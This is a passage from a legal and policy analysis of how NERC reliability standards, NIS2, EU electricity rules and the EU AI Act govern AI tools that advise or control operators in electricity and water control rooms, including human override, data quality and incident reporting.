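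Companies can use dated logs, voice recordings, transcripts and electronic messages to show that they complied. These records show who ordered what and when. They won't normally show that an order began as an AI recommendation, unless the operator mentioned it or the company chose to log it.

### Certificates, training and spoken confirmation

PER-003 requires a company to fill its real-time operating positions with people who hold the right NERC certificate, so it can't fill them with an AI agent. The standard doesn't specify how many people must be on shift or which decisions they must make themselves, so one certified person could lawfully supervise a good deal of automation.

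PER-005 is the best basis for training operators about AI. The company must list the real-time reliability tasks its operators perform, review the list every year and train operators for those tasks. It must also verify that each operator can do them, and verify again within six months of adding or changing a task. A company that installs a switching recommender has arguably changed the task of relieving an overload. If so, it should teach operators when the recommender tends to be wrong and check that they can manage without it. But because the company writes the list, it could decide that only the screen has changed and the task is the same.

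Some companies, mainly those responsible for the limits that guard against cascading outages, must also give operators emergency training on a simulator or similar technology. They could add a session in which the AI tool gives bad advice, though PER-005 doesn't require one.

PER-006 shows that NERC can write a rule about understanding automation. Staff who control a generator in real time must be trained on the operation of the protection systems and remedial action schemes that affect its output. However, the rule applies only to generating companies, and the equipment it covers follows fixed logic that an instructor can diagram.

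Under COM-002, when one person gives another a spoken Operating Instruction, the receiver must repeat it, though not necessarily word for word. The first person then confirms that the repetition is correct or reissues the instruction. If the receiver does not respond or does not understand, the first person must take an alternative action. Companies must train their people in this routine and assess at least once a year how well they follow it.

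The repeat-back routine catches mishearing, such as "breaker 15" for "breaker 50", but does little about bad advice. If an AI co-pilot drafts an order to open the wrong coupler and the control-room operator reads it out, the substation will repeat the wrong order accurately. An experienced person hearing the order may still question it, but that chance disappears when the order goes out electronically, because the repeat-back rule applies only to speech.

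### Must the company know when its analysis is wrong?

TOP-001 requires a grid company to ensure that a *Real-time Assessment* takes place at least every 30 minutes. The assessment checks the grid's present condition and what would happen if equipment failed, usually by combining state estimation with contingency analysis. TOP-010, for grid companies, and IRO-018, for regional coordinators, cover the quality of the data and analysis behind it. Of NERC's rules, these two standards come closest to requiring someone to notice that software has gone wrong.

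Each company needs a procedure for handling bad real-time data, with criteria for judging the data, a way to indicate its quality to the System Operator, and actions for dealing with problems. The problems described in NERC's *Technical Rationale TOP-010-1(i)* include readings outside a set range, meters that have stopped updating, and manually entered values that replace measured ones. NERC's *TOP-010-1* (2015), a draft of the standard, limits the duty to resolve problems to those with data that affects the Real-time Assessment.

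This helps a control-room operator review AI advice. If the tool relied on a frozen reading from one substation, a quality flag on the operator's own display may reveal it. But the operator would have to know which readings the tool used, and the standards don't require the tool to show them.

A second procedure must set criteria for the quality of the analysis, indicate that quality and say what the company will do about problems. NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019), a guide to complying with this requirement, suggests some criteria. A company can check how many steps the state estimator needed to reach a solution, how long ago it last solved, and how many contingencies went unsolved. It can also check the mismatch at each substation, the difference between the power flowing in and the power flowing out in the model.

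The requirement applies to an AI tool if the Real-time Assessment uses the tool's results. NERC's definition of the assessment does not prescribe a method and expressly allows third-party services. The guide applies the criteria to main and back-up tools, including in-house applications and results bought from a supplier. The company remains responsible for quality when someone else does the calculation. The rule therefore covers a vendor's AI, even if it runs on the vendor's machines.

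But the suggested criteria suit conventional software better than AI. Conventional software solves equations, so a large mismatch or a failure to converge shows that something is wrong. An AI model trained to predict which contingencies will cause overloads returns a score for every contingency, even on a day unlike any in its training data. The guide's criteria for in-house applications are that the servers work, the data arrives and any transfer limit the tool provides matches the operating guidelines. A badly wrong model could easily meet the first two, but the third is more useful because it compares the output with something independent.

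A company could build a better check by running the full calculation on a random sample of the contingencies that the AI passed as harmless. Suppose the AI screens 5,000 contingencies, flags 40 for full calculation and passes 4,960, two of which would cause overloads. If the company samples 200 of the 4,960, the chance of picking neither of the two bad ones is (4,760/4,960) × (4,759/4,959), or about 0.921, so one sample has roughly an 8% chance of revealing the problem. With a fresh sample every five minutes, the chance over an hour is 1 − 0.921¹², or about 63%. Sampling is therefore useful for discovering that a model is unreliable, but an operator could not count on it to catch today's overload in time.

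The guide also suggests statistical warnings, with a mild one when a quality measure moves more than two standard deviations from its usual value and a severe one beyond three. In an AI tool, these would detect a sudden deterioration, such as one after a bad update. CIP-010 checks a model's security when the model changes, while these criteria would keep testing its results afterwards. They would miss an error the tool had always made, because that error would be part of the usual value.

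These rules do not require a company to choose demanding criteria. The penalty table in NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* grades a data-quality procedure according to which required elements are missing. A company with a complete procedure but weak thresholds is therefore in a much better position than one with no thresholds, whatever their error rates.

The company must indicate the quality of data to the System Operator, but the requirement on analysis leaves out the words "to the System Operator". NERC's guide confirms that the company need not show analysis quality to its operators, because support engineers sometimes monitor it instead. A warning that the AI screener is performing badly could lawfully go only to a support engineer while the control-room operator keeps using the screener's results.

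NERC had described the standards more broadly when it sought approval. FERC's September 2016 order records NERC's explanation that they would give operators indications of the quality of information from both monitoring and analysis tools. The 2019 guide follows the text of the requirement more closely, and auditors defer to the examples in endorsed guidance. The guide acknowledges that operators are "highly dependent" on these tools and calls it extremely important for them to recognise erroneous results. It recommends alarms for operators as well as support staff, and a single display with traffic-light colours. Any company that uses AI in its assessment would do well to follow that advice, since the person relying on the result most needs the warning.

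Several AI tools already in use fall partly or wholly outside both standards. GridOptions plans the evening before, so it isn't part of a Real-time Assessment, and neither is a day-ahead forecast. A live co-pilot is partly covered. If its diagnosis of an overload feeds the assessment, the company needs criteria for the diagnosis, but the remedy it proposes isn't an assessment of existing or potential conditions. The standards also require a separate monitor that alerts operators when the alarm software fails, but an AI triage tool that keeps running and ranks the vital alarm last hasn't failed in that sense.

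If the AI tool stops working, the 30-minute duty still applies. NERC's *Real-time Assessments* (2023), which presents joint advice with FERC, recommends regular drills and a backup plan with a set trigger, such as 10 or 15 minutes without a working tool. A company that had let its conventional contingency analysis lapse because the AI was faster would have trouble carrying out such a plan.

NERC is revising its definition of a Real-time Assessment in response to a FERC order, and PJM (2026) lists a February 2026 webinar on the changes. The order concerns solar, wind and battery plants that connect through power electronics, so the new definition is unlikely to mention AI, but a broader one could bring more tools under TOP-010.

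### What machines may already do without asking

Grid companies have let machines act alone for decades. The most routine example is *automatic generation control*, which adjusts power plants' output every few seconds. It starts from the area control error, which measures how far a company's area is from doing its share to balance the grid. Leaving out small corrections, the formula is:

ACE = (NIₐ − NIₛ) − 10B(Fₐ − Fₛ)

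Here NIₐ and NIₛ are the actual and scheduled net exports in megawatts, and Fₐ and Fₛ are the actual and scheduled frequencies in hertz. B is a negative number that describes how much the area should respond to a 0.1 hertz change in frequency. Suppose exports are on schedule, B is −100 and frequency has fallen from 60 to 59.98 hertz. The error is then −20 megawatts, and the software signals plants to produce about 20 megawatts more. Another NERC standard, BAL-005, requires companies to collect the data for this calculation at least every six seconds. No standard requires anyone to approve each adjustment separately, which would be impossible.

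*Under-frequency load shedding* is more drastic. When a large loss of generation pulls the frequency down to preset levels, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers that people have chosen in advance. Under PRC-006, planners must design the programme to cope with a shortfall of up to 25% of demand in an area that has separated from the rest of the grid. They must reassess the design at least every five years, and review how it performed within a year of any qualifying event that triggers it.

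Shedding load to relieve an overloaded line is usually a human decision. EOP-011, the standard on emergency operations, requires companies to plan for "operator-controlled manual Load shedding" and to be able to carry it out quickly enough in an emergency. Operators must therefore be able to shed load themselves, but the standard doesn't forbid a company from installing an automatic scheme as well.

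Such a scheme would probably be a *remedial action scheme*. NERC defines these as schemes that detect "predetermined System conditions" and automatically take corrective action, such as tripping generators, disconnecting customers or reconfiguring the grid. A typical one might trip two units at a hydroelectric plant if either of the plant's two main lines fails while output is high.

Under PRC-012, the owner of an autonomous scheme must send its design to the regional coordinator before putting it into service. The coordinator normally has four months to review the design, and the owner must resolve every reliability issue it raises and obtain its approval. Planners re-evaluate the scheme at least every five years, and consider what would happen if it operated by mistake or if one component failed. When a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner has 120 days to analyse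 its performance. The owner must also test the scheme at least every six years, or every twelve for schemes with limited impact.

The standards thus allow some actions without human approval at the time, provided that people have examined the design beforehand and study the results. An owner must repeat the review if it changes a scheme's logic, the conditions the scheme monitors or the actions the scheme takes, unless the change only corrects an error in the logic. Retraining an AI model would almost certainly count as a change of logic, so PRC-012 would require a review for the kind of update that CIP-010 may not cover.

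It is doubtful, though, that a learned controller counts as a remedial action scheme. For example, a tool might open busbar couplers by itself whenever its model predicts that a different layout would be safer. It reconfigures the grid automatically, which fits the definition. But the model uses thousands of measurements, and nobody wrote down in advance the conditions under which the tool will act. A company could argue that these conditions are not "predetermined". A regional coordinator could reply that loading above a line's rating is a predetermined condition, regardless of how the tool selects a remedy.

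The company has a fair argument about the rule's wording, but the coordinator has the better argument about its purpose, since a less predictable scheme needs more scrutiny. If the company's reading prevailed, the tool's switching would count as the company's "own actions" under TOP-001, and the company could put the tool into service without the coordinator's approval. The definition needs amending before many such tools are in use.

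### NERC's "final input"

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations takes a clearer position than any NERC standard, saying that the control-room operator should have "the final input". Decision support and co-pilot tools easily meet this condition, but active control meets it only if the tool waits for approval. The position is therefore probably best read as covering decisions that operators now make themselves, not the automatic schemes above.

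Like NERC's other guidance, the white paper is not enforceable, so an auditor cannot cite a company for ignoring it. It could still serve as evidence of good practice, for example if a state regulator asked after an outage why a company had stopped requiring the operator's approval.

The white paper also cannot change who is legally responsible. The standards bind companies, so regulators penalise the company whether a person or a program made the mistake. The exceptions in TOP-001 do not include following a tool's recommendation. NERC can also withdraw an individual operator's certificate for serious misconduct, a personal penalty that does not apply to software.

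### If the operator refuses to shed load

Suppose at 16:00 the flow on a group of lines rises above a limit that protects against cascading outages, and the company has 30 minutes to bring it back under the limit. At 16:05 an AI tool recommends disconnecting 200 megawatts of customers. The control-room operator refuses because a gas plant is due to start at 16:20 and should reduce the flow. The plant fails to start, and the tool's recommendation turns out to have been right.

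If the flow is still too high at 16:30, an auditor can easily establish a breach, because TOP-001 forbids a company to exceed such a limit for longer than the time allowed. This would be a breach whether or not the company had bought the tool. If the operator had brought the flow back within the limit some other way by 16:25, the company would not have breached that requirement, however firmly the tool had recommended shedding load.

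The auditor would have a harder case if a line tripped at 16:15 and the outage spread. The 30 minutes would not have run out, so the auditor would have to cite either the general duty to act or the duty to start the company's operating plan once it has identified that a limit has been exceeded. Waiting for the gas plant may well have been part of that plan. In hindsight the operator chose wrongly, but they were still acting, as the general duty requires.

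Whether the AI tool is part of the company's Real-time Assessment could also matter. The company must start the plan for problems it identifies through real-time monitoring or that assessment, so a warning from a tool used in the assessment counts. If the company ran the tool separately and only the tool detected the danger, the company could argue that it never "identified" the problem as the rule requires. This gives companies an unfortunate reason to keep their best warning tool outside the assessment. The argument would fail if the regional coordinator had ordered the company to shed load, because refusing that order without a valid exception breaches IRO-001.

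In the reverse case, the flow was never above the limit, and the tool misread it because one measurement was an hour old. The operator accepts the advice, and 200 megawatts of customers lose power unnecessarily. The auditor can hardly cite the duty to act, since the operator did act to protect the grid. TOP-010 is a more promising basis for a violation, because the company may have had no criteria for stale data or may not have shown the operator a quality flag. PER-005 might apply if the company had changed the load-shedding task and never verified that its operators could perform it. If the data procedure was complete and working and the training met the requirements, there may be no violation, although the company must report a loss of firm load that size under EOP-004, the event reporting standard.

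The standards therefore penalise a missed action more readily than a needless one. An operator who is unsure about advice to shed load is legally safer accepting it, even though customers and politicians may be angry. A log of correct warnings that the operator rejected would also look bad in any investigation. A dated note of the operator's reasons would help the company explain the refusal, but none of these standards requires one.

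## What do NIS2 and EU electricity rules demand of companies that rely on AI?

NIS2 requires infrastructure companies to secure the computers that run their AI tools, and EU electricity law requires grid companies to certify the people in their control rooms. Neither requires a person to approve an AI recommendation. NIS2 applies to more AI tools than NERC's CIP standards do, because it has no equivalent of the 15-minute test.

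### Which companies does NIS2 cover?

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, covers 18 sectors. Eleven, including energy, transport, health, drinking water and waste water, count as highly critical. The other seven include food, chemicals and waste management. Within electricity, NIS2 covers companies that generate, transmit, distribute or sell power, and some that store it or run charging points.

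NIS2 generally applies to companies that are at least medium-sized, meaning they have 50 or more staff, or a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. It also covers some smaller companies, for example if a disruption of their service could significantly affect public safety or health.

NIS2 divides these companies into "essential" and "important" entities. Large companies in the highly critical sectors are essential, and this normally includes a national grid company. Most others are important. Both groups have the same security and reporting duties, but authorities supervise them differently.

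| | Essential | Important |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A large grid or water company | A medium-sized water company |
| Supervision | Inspections and audits at any time | Only after signs of a possible breach |
| Maximum fine must be at least | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Authorities can seek a temporary ban on the chief executive | Yes, as a last resort | No |

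A company can also become essential through the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a companion law on threats such as floods, sabotage and accidents. Governments decide which companies it covers. A company qualifies if it provides an essential service, its critical infrastructure is in the country, and a serious incident would significantly disrupt that service or others that depend on it. Governments consider, among other things, how many people use the service and how long they could manage without it.

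Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify these companies, and must notify each one within a month. A company's main duties start ten months after it is notified, which for many will be in the first half of 2027. Any company identified this way is essential under NIS2, whatever its size.

### What must a company do about its AI tools?

The main duty, in Article 21 of NIS2, is to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the security of the systems a company uses for its operations or to provide its services. The duty applies regardless of how quickly a failure would do harm or whether a tool gives advice or controls equipment. It covers TenneT's GridOptions, which plans switching the evening before, as well as a day-ahead demand forecast or a language model in a vendor's cloud. A company could argue that all three fall outside most of the CIP rules.

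NIS2 is much less specific, which is a disadvantage. Article 21 lists ten areas that the measures must cover, such as incident handling, access control and encryption, but leaves most of the detail to national authorities and the companies. Three of these areas matter most for AI.

NIS2 requires a company to consider the vulnerabilities of each direct supplier, the overall quality of the supplier's products and how securely the supplier develops them. "Overall quality" gives a company a reason to ask an AI vendor for error rates. But the phrase appears in a provision on supply-chain security, so an authority would struggle to fine a company for buying a secure but mediocre forecasting model.

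*Continuity.* A company must plan for backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. If its control-room operators rely on AI for switching plans, it should plan how they would work without it. This is probably the most useful part of NIS2 for human override, because an operator who cannot plan switching without the tool will struggle to judge its advice. However, the duty covers tools that stop working, and a tool that gives bad advice may appear to be working normally.

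Under NIS2, a company must address security when it buys, develops and maintains its systems. NIS2 has no fixed list of baseline items like the one in CIP-010, so this duty applies even when a vendor replaces only a model's weights. But as under CIP-010, the company has to check only the new model's security, not the quality of its advice.

Article 20 requires a company's management body, usually its board, to approve the security measures and oversee how the company carries them out. Member states must make it possible to hold the body's members liable if the company breaches Article 21. They must also require those members to take training in cybersecurity risks, but need only encourage companies to offer similar training to employees. Article 21 separately requires cybersecurity training, but that training need not cover how an AI tool can be wrong.

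NIS2 doesn't require human approval, but a board could make it one of the company's security measures. If an intruder takes over a switching tool, an operator who must approve each action limits the damage. NIS2 would then require the board to oversee the policy and allow the authority to demand evidence that control rooms followed it.

An authority can also issue binding instructions on measures to prevent or remedy an incident. If corrupted measurements caused a company's AI tool to err, the authority could conceivably order the company to have a person approve the tool's actions until the company fixed the problem, but the order would apply only to that company and situation.

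### Where does AI appear in NIS2?

NIS2 mentions AI only in two of its 144 recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law but impose no duties. One encourages member states to promote AI that detects and prevents cyberattacks, and adds that any use of AI should comply with data protection law. The other encourages companies to adopt AI or machine learning, where appropriate, to improve their security. Neither concerns AI that forecasts demand or recommends grid switching.

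None of NIS2's 46 articles mentions AI or gives anyone a right to override an automated decision. The word "human" appears only in the phrase "human resources", and "oversight" only in the name of a financial-sector body. In a passage of the recitals on protecting communications networks, however, the European Parliament and Council wrote that "automated access decisions", in which software decides who may enter a system, should be promoted.

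Under Article 20 of NIS2, the board must see that the company carries out its security measures, which include AI tools such as software that disconnects a computer when it detects suspicious traffic. The board could do this by reviewing quarterly reports while the software disconnects computers without human approval. Some commentators nevertheless read NIS2 as requiring human oversight of AI security tools. They could cite the board's duty as support, but that duty doesn't require a person to review each disconnection.

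Data protection law offers even less support. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The restriction might matter if a security tool's output automatically led to an employee's dismissal, but it doesn't cover decisions that affect only equipment, such as a substation.

A better argument relies on the word "appropriate" in Article 21. An AI security tool that disconnected an energy management system during a storm could do more harm than the attack it had detected, so an authority could reasonably conclude that such a tool needs a person's approval before it disconnects anything vital. But for an office laptop, waiting for approval might only give the attacker more time. The commentators' advice is therefore sensible for some tools, but NIS2 has no such general requirement.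 The EU's explicit duties on human oversight are in the AI Act.

### Do the electricity rules give a person the final decision?

Two further EU regulations apply specifically to electricity. The newer one, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366* (2024), is a cybersecurity code for companies whose failure could disturb electricity flows between countries. It entered into force in June 2024 and sets minimum and advanced security requirements, according to *Network Code on Cybersecurity (NCCS)*, an outline by APG, Austria's grid company. Companies must assess their cybersecurity risks and set up systems to manage information security. The advanced requirements apply to the companies that could do the most harm.

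The advanced requirements protect assets that are necessary for a company's most critical processes. As under CIP, a company could argue that an AI co-pilot isn't necessary because operators can manage without it, but NIS2 would still cover the co-pilot.

The companies with the greatest potential impact must also hold a cybersecurity exercise every three years, according to Industrial News' *The EU's new cybersecurity network code unpacked*. A company could use the exercise to test whether its operators notice when an AI tool is fed false measurements, although the code doesn't require this test. The code also requires companies to report serious cyberattacks within four hours. It doesn't give control-room operators any power over an AI tool that hasn't been attacked.

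The other regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), is closer to NERC's operating and personnel standards. It is known as the system operation guideline but is binding. It defines five states for a transmission grid: normal, alert, emergency, blackout and restoration. In the normal state, power flows and voltages are within security limits and frequency is close to target. Each grid company must monitor its grid in real time and run a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes.

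When a limit is at risk of being breached, the company must prepare and activate remedial actions. These include opening a busbar coupler, changing a transformer's settings, paying a power plant to change its output and, in serious cases, disconnecting customers. The company must choose effective and economical actions and consider the risks, including a fault caused by the switching itself. An AI tool can help it choose, but the company remains responsible for the choice.

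The guideline doesn't reserve that choice for a person. EU electricity law defines a remedial action as a measure that a grid company applies "manually or automatically". For frequency control, the guideline provides for an automatic process in which software calculates the adjustment and sends it to power plants without waiting for a person to act. Nothing in these rules obviously prevents an EU grid company from removing a human step as Swissgrid did.

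The guideline does contain one right to refuse a recommendation. Regional centres study the security of several countries' grids together and propose remedial actions. A grid company must evaluate each proposal and may reject it, but must explain any refusal to the centre. A similar rule for AI recommendations would give operators a clear right to refuse and create a record of their reasons. The existing rule, however, covers only the centres' proposals, so it doesn't give operators a right to refuse recommendations from their own company's software. The EU's 2019 Electricity Regulation has since narrowed the rule by requiring grid companies to carry out the centres' coordinated actions on grid security unless doing so would breach the companies' own security limits.

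A grid company must ensure that its essential control-room tools, including state estimation, security analysis and the means to operate circuit breakers, are available, reliable and redundant. It must also have a continuity plan for losing these tools and review the plan every year. If an AI model took over part of the security analysis, these duties would apply to the model. "Reliable" could be read to require correct results, but the rest of the provision is about keeping tools running.

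Staff need a certificate to work unsupervised in real-time grid operation. To get one, they must complete a training programme and pass a formal oral, written or practical assessment. The training must cover the systems operators use at work and how to recognise and respond to exceptional situations. Part of it must take place in a simulated control room. These requirements are a good legal basis for teaching operators when an AI tool tends to be wrong.

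Each EU grid company certifies its own operators, whereas in North America NERC issues the certificates. An EU company can therefore add AI to its assessment without waiting for a national examination to change, but it can also set an easy test. The EU certificate, like NERC's, does not reserve any decisions for its holder.

### A wrong recommendation causes an outage

Suppose that at one o'clock on a Monday, an AI co-pilot at a European grid company recommends opening a busbar coupler. The control-room operator accepts. A neighbouring line overloads and trips, and 60,000 customers lose power for two hours, although nobody has broken into the company's computers.

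The company must report the outage under NIS2 only if it was a "significant incident". The outage was clearly significant, because it severely disrupted the company's service, but it is less clear whether it was an incident.

NIS2 defines an incident as an event compromising the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of services offered by or accessible through computer systems. The event doesn't have to be an attack. NIS2 takes an "all-hazards approach", and its recitals list system failures and human error among the dangers companies must guard against. A company must also indicate in its first report whether it suspects a malicious act, which implies that some incidents are not malicious.

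Whether a wrong recommendation counts as an incident depends on why it was wrong. If a communications link failed and the AI tool was still using solar readings from noon, the data had lost its integrity or availability. The same is true if a faulty update corrupted the model. Both cases are incidents, and the outage makes them reportable.

If the data was correct and the software ran as designed, but the model misjudged an unusual pattern of power flows, the error is probably not an incident under NIS2. The word "compromising" suggests that something sound became unsound, and here nothing had changed. If every wrong output counted, every poor weather forecast would be an incident. A national authority could still disagree, because the ISO/IEC 27000 standards on information security, which NIS2's recitals cite, define integrity as "accuracy and completeness", and a wrong recommendation is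 not accurate.

The power cut itself probably doesn't count as the incident, even though it compromised the availability of a service. NIS2's definition of an incident covers services that computer systems offer or give access to, and electricity reaches customers through wires. NIS2 also separates the incident from its effect on the company's service, since it requires companies to report incidents that have a significant impact on their services.

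The company might well report the outage anyway. It has to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and by Tuesday afternoon it may not know whether old data or bad judgment caused it. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report, including the likely root cause, within a month of that notification. Reporting does not in itself increase the company's liability, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise sending the warning.

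If the operator had rejected the recommendation, there would have been no outage and nothing the company had to report. Companies may report near misses voluntarily, but only if the event could have compromised data or a computer service. NIS2 reports are therefore unlikely to show how often operators successfully override bad advice.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive could fill part of this gap. It defines an incident as an event that significantly disrupts an essential service or could do so, whether or not a computer is involved. Once its duties apply to a company, it must normally notify the authorities of such an incident within 24 hours. Whether the Monday outage would qualify depends on how many people it affected, for how long and over how large an area, not on the reason for the bad recommendation.

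### The same test at a water company

Suppose a water company with 120 staff uses an AI tool that recommends how much chlorine to add to river water. After a storm, the tool recommends too little, and the control-room operator accepts the recommendation. The next day, a laboratory finds bacteria in the water, and the company tells 40,000 households to boil their water.

Whether this is an incident again depends on the cause. If a digital sensor had failed and was reporting the river as much cleaner than it was, the data had lost its integrity and there was an incident. If the sensors were accurate but the model had not been trained on data from river water like this, there probably was no incident.

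Although the pumps never stopped and every household still had water, the event could be significant because NIS2 also counts an incident as significant if it causes other people considerable material or non-material damage. A boil-water notice for 40,000 households would very likely meet that test, especially if anyone fell ill.

The 24-hour reporting period also starts later, because it runs only from when the company becomes aware of a significant incident. An outage is obvious within seconds, but this company learned of the problem a day later. If it took another week to trace the contamination to a faulty sensor, it could argue that the period started then. Drinking water law separately requires it to warn consumers promptly when water may endanger their health.

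With 120 staff, the water company is probably an important entity, so the authority would normally investigate only after signs of a breach. A small-town waterworks with 30 staff might not fall under NIS2 unless the state had identified it as critical. Waterworks also have no close equivalent of the system operation guideline, which requires certified control-room staff across the EU. The water company's operator may therefore have less formal training than the grid company's. NIS2 gives neither operator a right to refuse the AI's advice.

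### Has every country adopted NIS2, and what is changing?

Member states had to write NIS2 into national law by 17 October 2024, but most missed the deadline. The Commission began infringement proceedings against 23 of them that November and sent further warnings to 19 in May 2025, according to *NIS2 Addresses EU Compliance Gaps*, an overview by the vendor Bright Defense. Bulgaria's parliament has since passed its law, according to Vesti.bg's *Приеха на второ четене промени в Закона за киберсигурност*. The Bulgarian government can restrict particular technologies from outside the EU, and companies that already use them normally have three years to stop.

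France is more than two years late in putting NIS2 into national law. Its National Assembly approved a bill on 17 November 2026 by 464 votes to 64, according to ChannelNews' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026), but a joint committee of both chambers still has to agree on the text. The bill, which also puts the Critical Entities Resilience Directive into French law, would cover more than 18,000 companies. It goes further than NIS2's articles on suppliers by explicitly addressing technological lock-in and the ability to stop using critical software, which could help a company drop an AI tool whose advice has become worse.

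The Commission proposed changes to NIS2 on 20 January 2026 that would simplify compliance and clarify which companies are covered. The summary in the European Parliament's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* does not mention AI. *Easing the NIS2 Burden*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, concludes that the core security duties would stay much the same.

Some of the changes could still affect companies that use AI in control rooms. *New EU Cybersecurity Package* (Karniyevich, 2026) describes a one-megawatt threshold that would remove the smallest electricity producers from NIS2. A new category of "small mid-caps", companies somewhat larger than medium-sized ones, would generally count as important instead of essential, so authorities would inspect some regional energy and water companies only after signs of a breach.

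The third proposed change would stop member states from adding requirements to security measures that the Commission has already specified in detail. Member states can currently set stricter cybersecurity requirements, so one could require human approval for certain automated actions. If the Commission wrote detailed rules for the energy sector and left out human approval, a member state might no longer be able to require it as a cybersecurity measure.

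The new rules are unlikely to apply before 2028, because the Commission hopes for a political agreement by early 2027 and member states would then have a year to change their laws. In June 2026 Parliament was still preparing its position, according to BILL's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*, a legislative tracker.

A separate package, the Digital Omnibus, would change how companies report incidents. The Commission proposed a single EU reporting portal in November 2025. On 21 October 2026 the Council instead backed one entry point in each member state, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Negotiations will start once Parliament has adopted its position. A company in the Monday outage case could more easily find where to send its report, but would still have to decide whether a wrong recommendation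 is an incident.

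## When does the EU AI Act require human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of an infrastructure company's AI tool only if the tool counts as a "safety component". The Act explicitly requires that the people overseeing such a tool be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. NERC standards, NIS2 and EU electricity law contain no such explicit requirement. But the European Commission interprets "safety component" narrowly, so the duty would not cover many of the tools that advise control-room operators.

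### How a control-room tool becomes high-risk

The Act places its main duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 2 of that list covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. (Another list covers AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.)

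The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

The amendment also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance, optimisation, efficiency and automation. However, a system still qualifies if its failure "would endanger health and safety", even if its vendor calls it an optimiser.

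Recital 55 describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

Adding a human approval step doesn't take a tool out of the high-risk class. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a person's involvement doesn't change a system's purpose or the area where a company uses it. Under CIP, by contrast, a company can argue that an AI tool is not a protected asset because an operator has to accept its advice.

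### What does Article 14 require of the tool?

Article 14 requires the *provider*, usually the vendor, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Its fourth paragraph lists five things those people must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose a tool monitors a grid's measurements and warns control-room operators when the voltage in a region is close to collapse.

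Operators must be able to understand the tool's capabilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour. For example, if the vendor trained it before the region had many solar parks, operators need to know that it may make mistakes on sunny afternoons. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the tool's accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous. A company buying the tool would therefore receive the information on errors that CIP-013 lets vendors withhold.

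The second item is automation bias, which the Act names. Operators must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for a person's decision. This wording fits commission errors better than omission errors, because if a tool fails to detect a collapsing voltage and gives no alert, it is debatable whether it has produced an "output". A green "normal" light presumably would count as one.

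Operators must also be able to interpret the output correctly. If the tool displays 0.8, they need to know whether that is an 80% chance of collapse or only a score for ranking warnings.

Under the fourth item, operators must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the tool, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Operators can easily disregard a warning, but if the tool also disconnected customers by itself, the vendor would have to build in a way to cancel or undo the disconnection.

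Operators must be able to intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For a tool that switches equipment, a safe halt takes some engineering, because a sequence that stops halfway can leave a substation in a worse state than before.

Article 14 requires human approval of each action only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In critical infrastructure, a company could automate a whole task, as Swissgrid did with balancing energy, if operators could supervise the system and stop it.

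Providers of AI tools for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance before the tools go on sale, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use that can currently require an independent assessment. National market surveillance authorities can examine the tools later.

### What must the infrastructure company do?

Article 26 requires the *deployer*, here the infrastructure company, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. Operators need authority because the ability to reject a recommendation is of little use if their manager forbids them to use it. The duty to give operators authority resembles the one that NERC retired in 2017, but it covers only high-risk AI.

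The company must monitor the tool and suspend its use if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Unlike the security logs that CIP-007 requires, these must record events that help people monitor how the tool works and identify risks. They would help an investigator reconstruct what the tool did, but they need not include the operator's reasons for accepting or rejecting its advice. Before using the tool at work, the company must also inform the affected employees and their representatives.

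The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. These include "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure, as well as deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The two-hour outage in the Monday example was serious but hardly irreversible, so the company might have nothing to report under the Act unless the outage also caused one of the other harms.

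Article 26 leaves staffing to the company. It sets no minimum number of people on shift and no maximum number of AI tools that one person can oversee. A single control-room operator could be assigned to oversee six AI tools during a storm, although one could argue that the operator would lack the necessary support that the article also requires.

A company that develops its own tool is both provider and deployer, so it must comply with both articles. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that a company can also become a provider by accident if it uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. A grid company that turned a general-purpose chatbot into a system for detecting dangerous grid conditions would probably take on the provider's duties under Article 14.

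### The Commission's narrow reading

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says national authorities are very likely to follow them.

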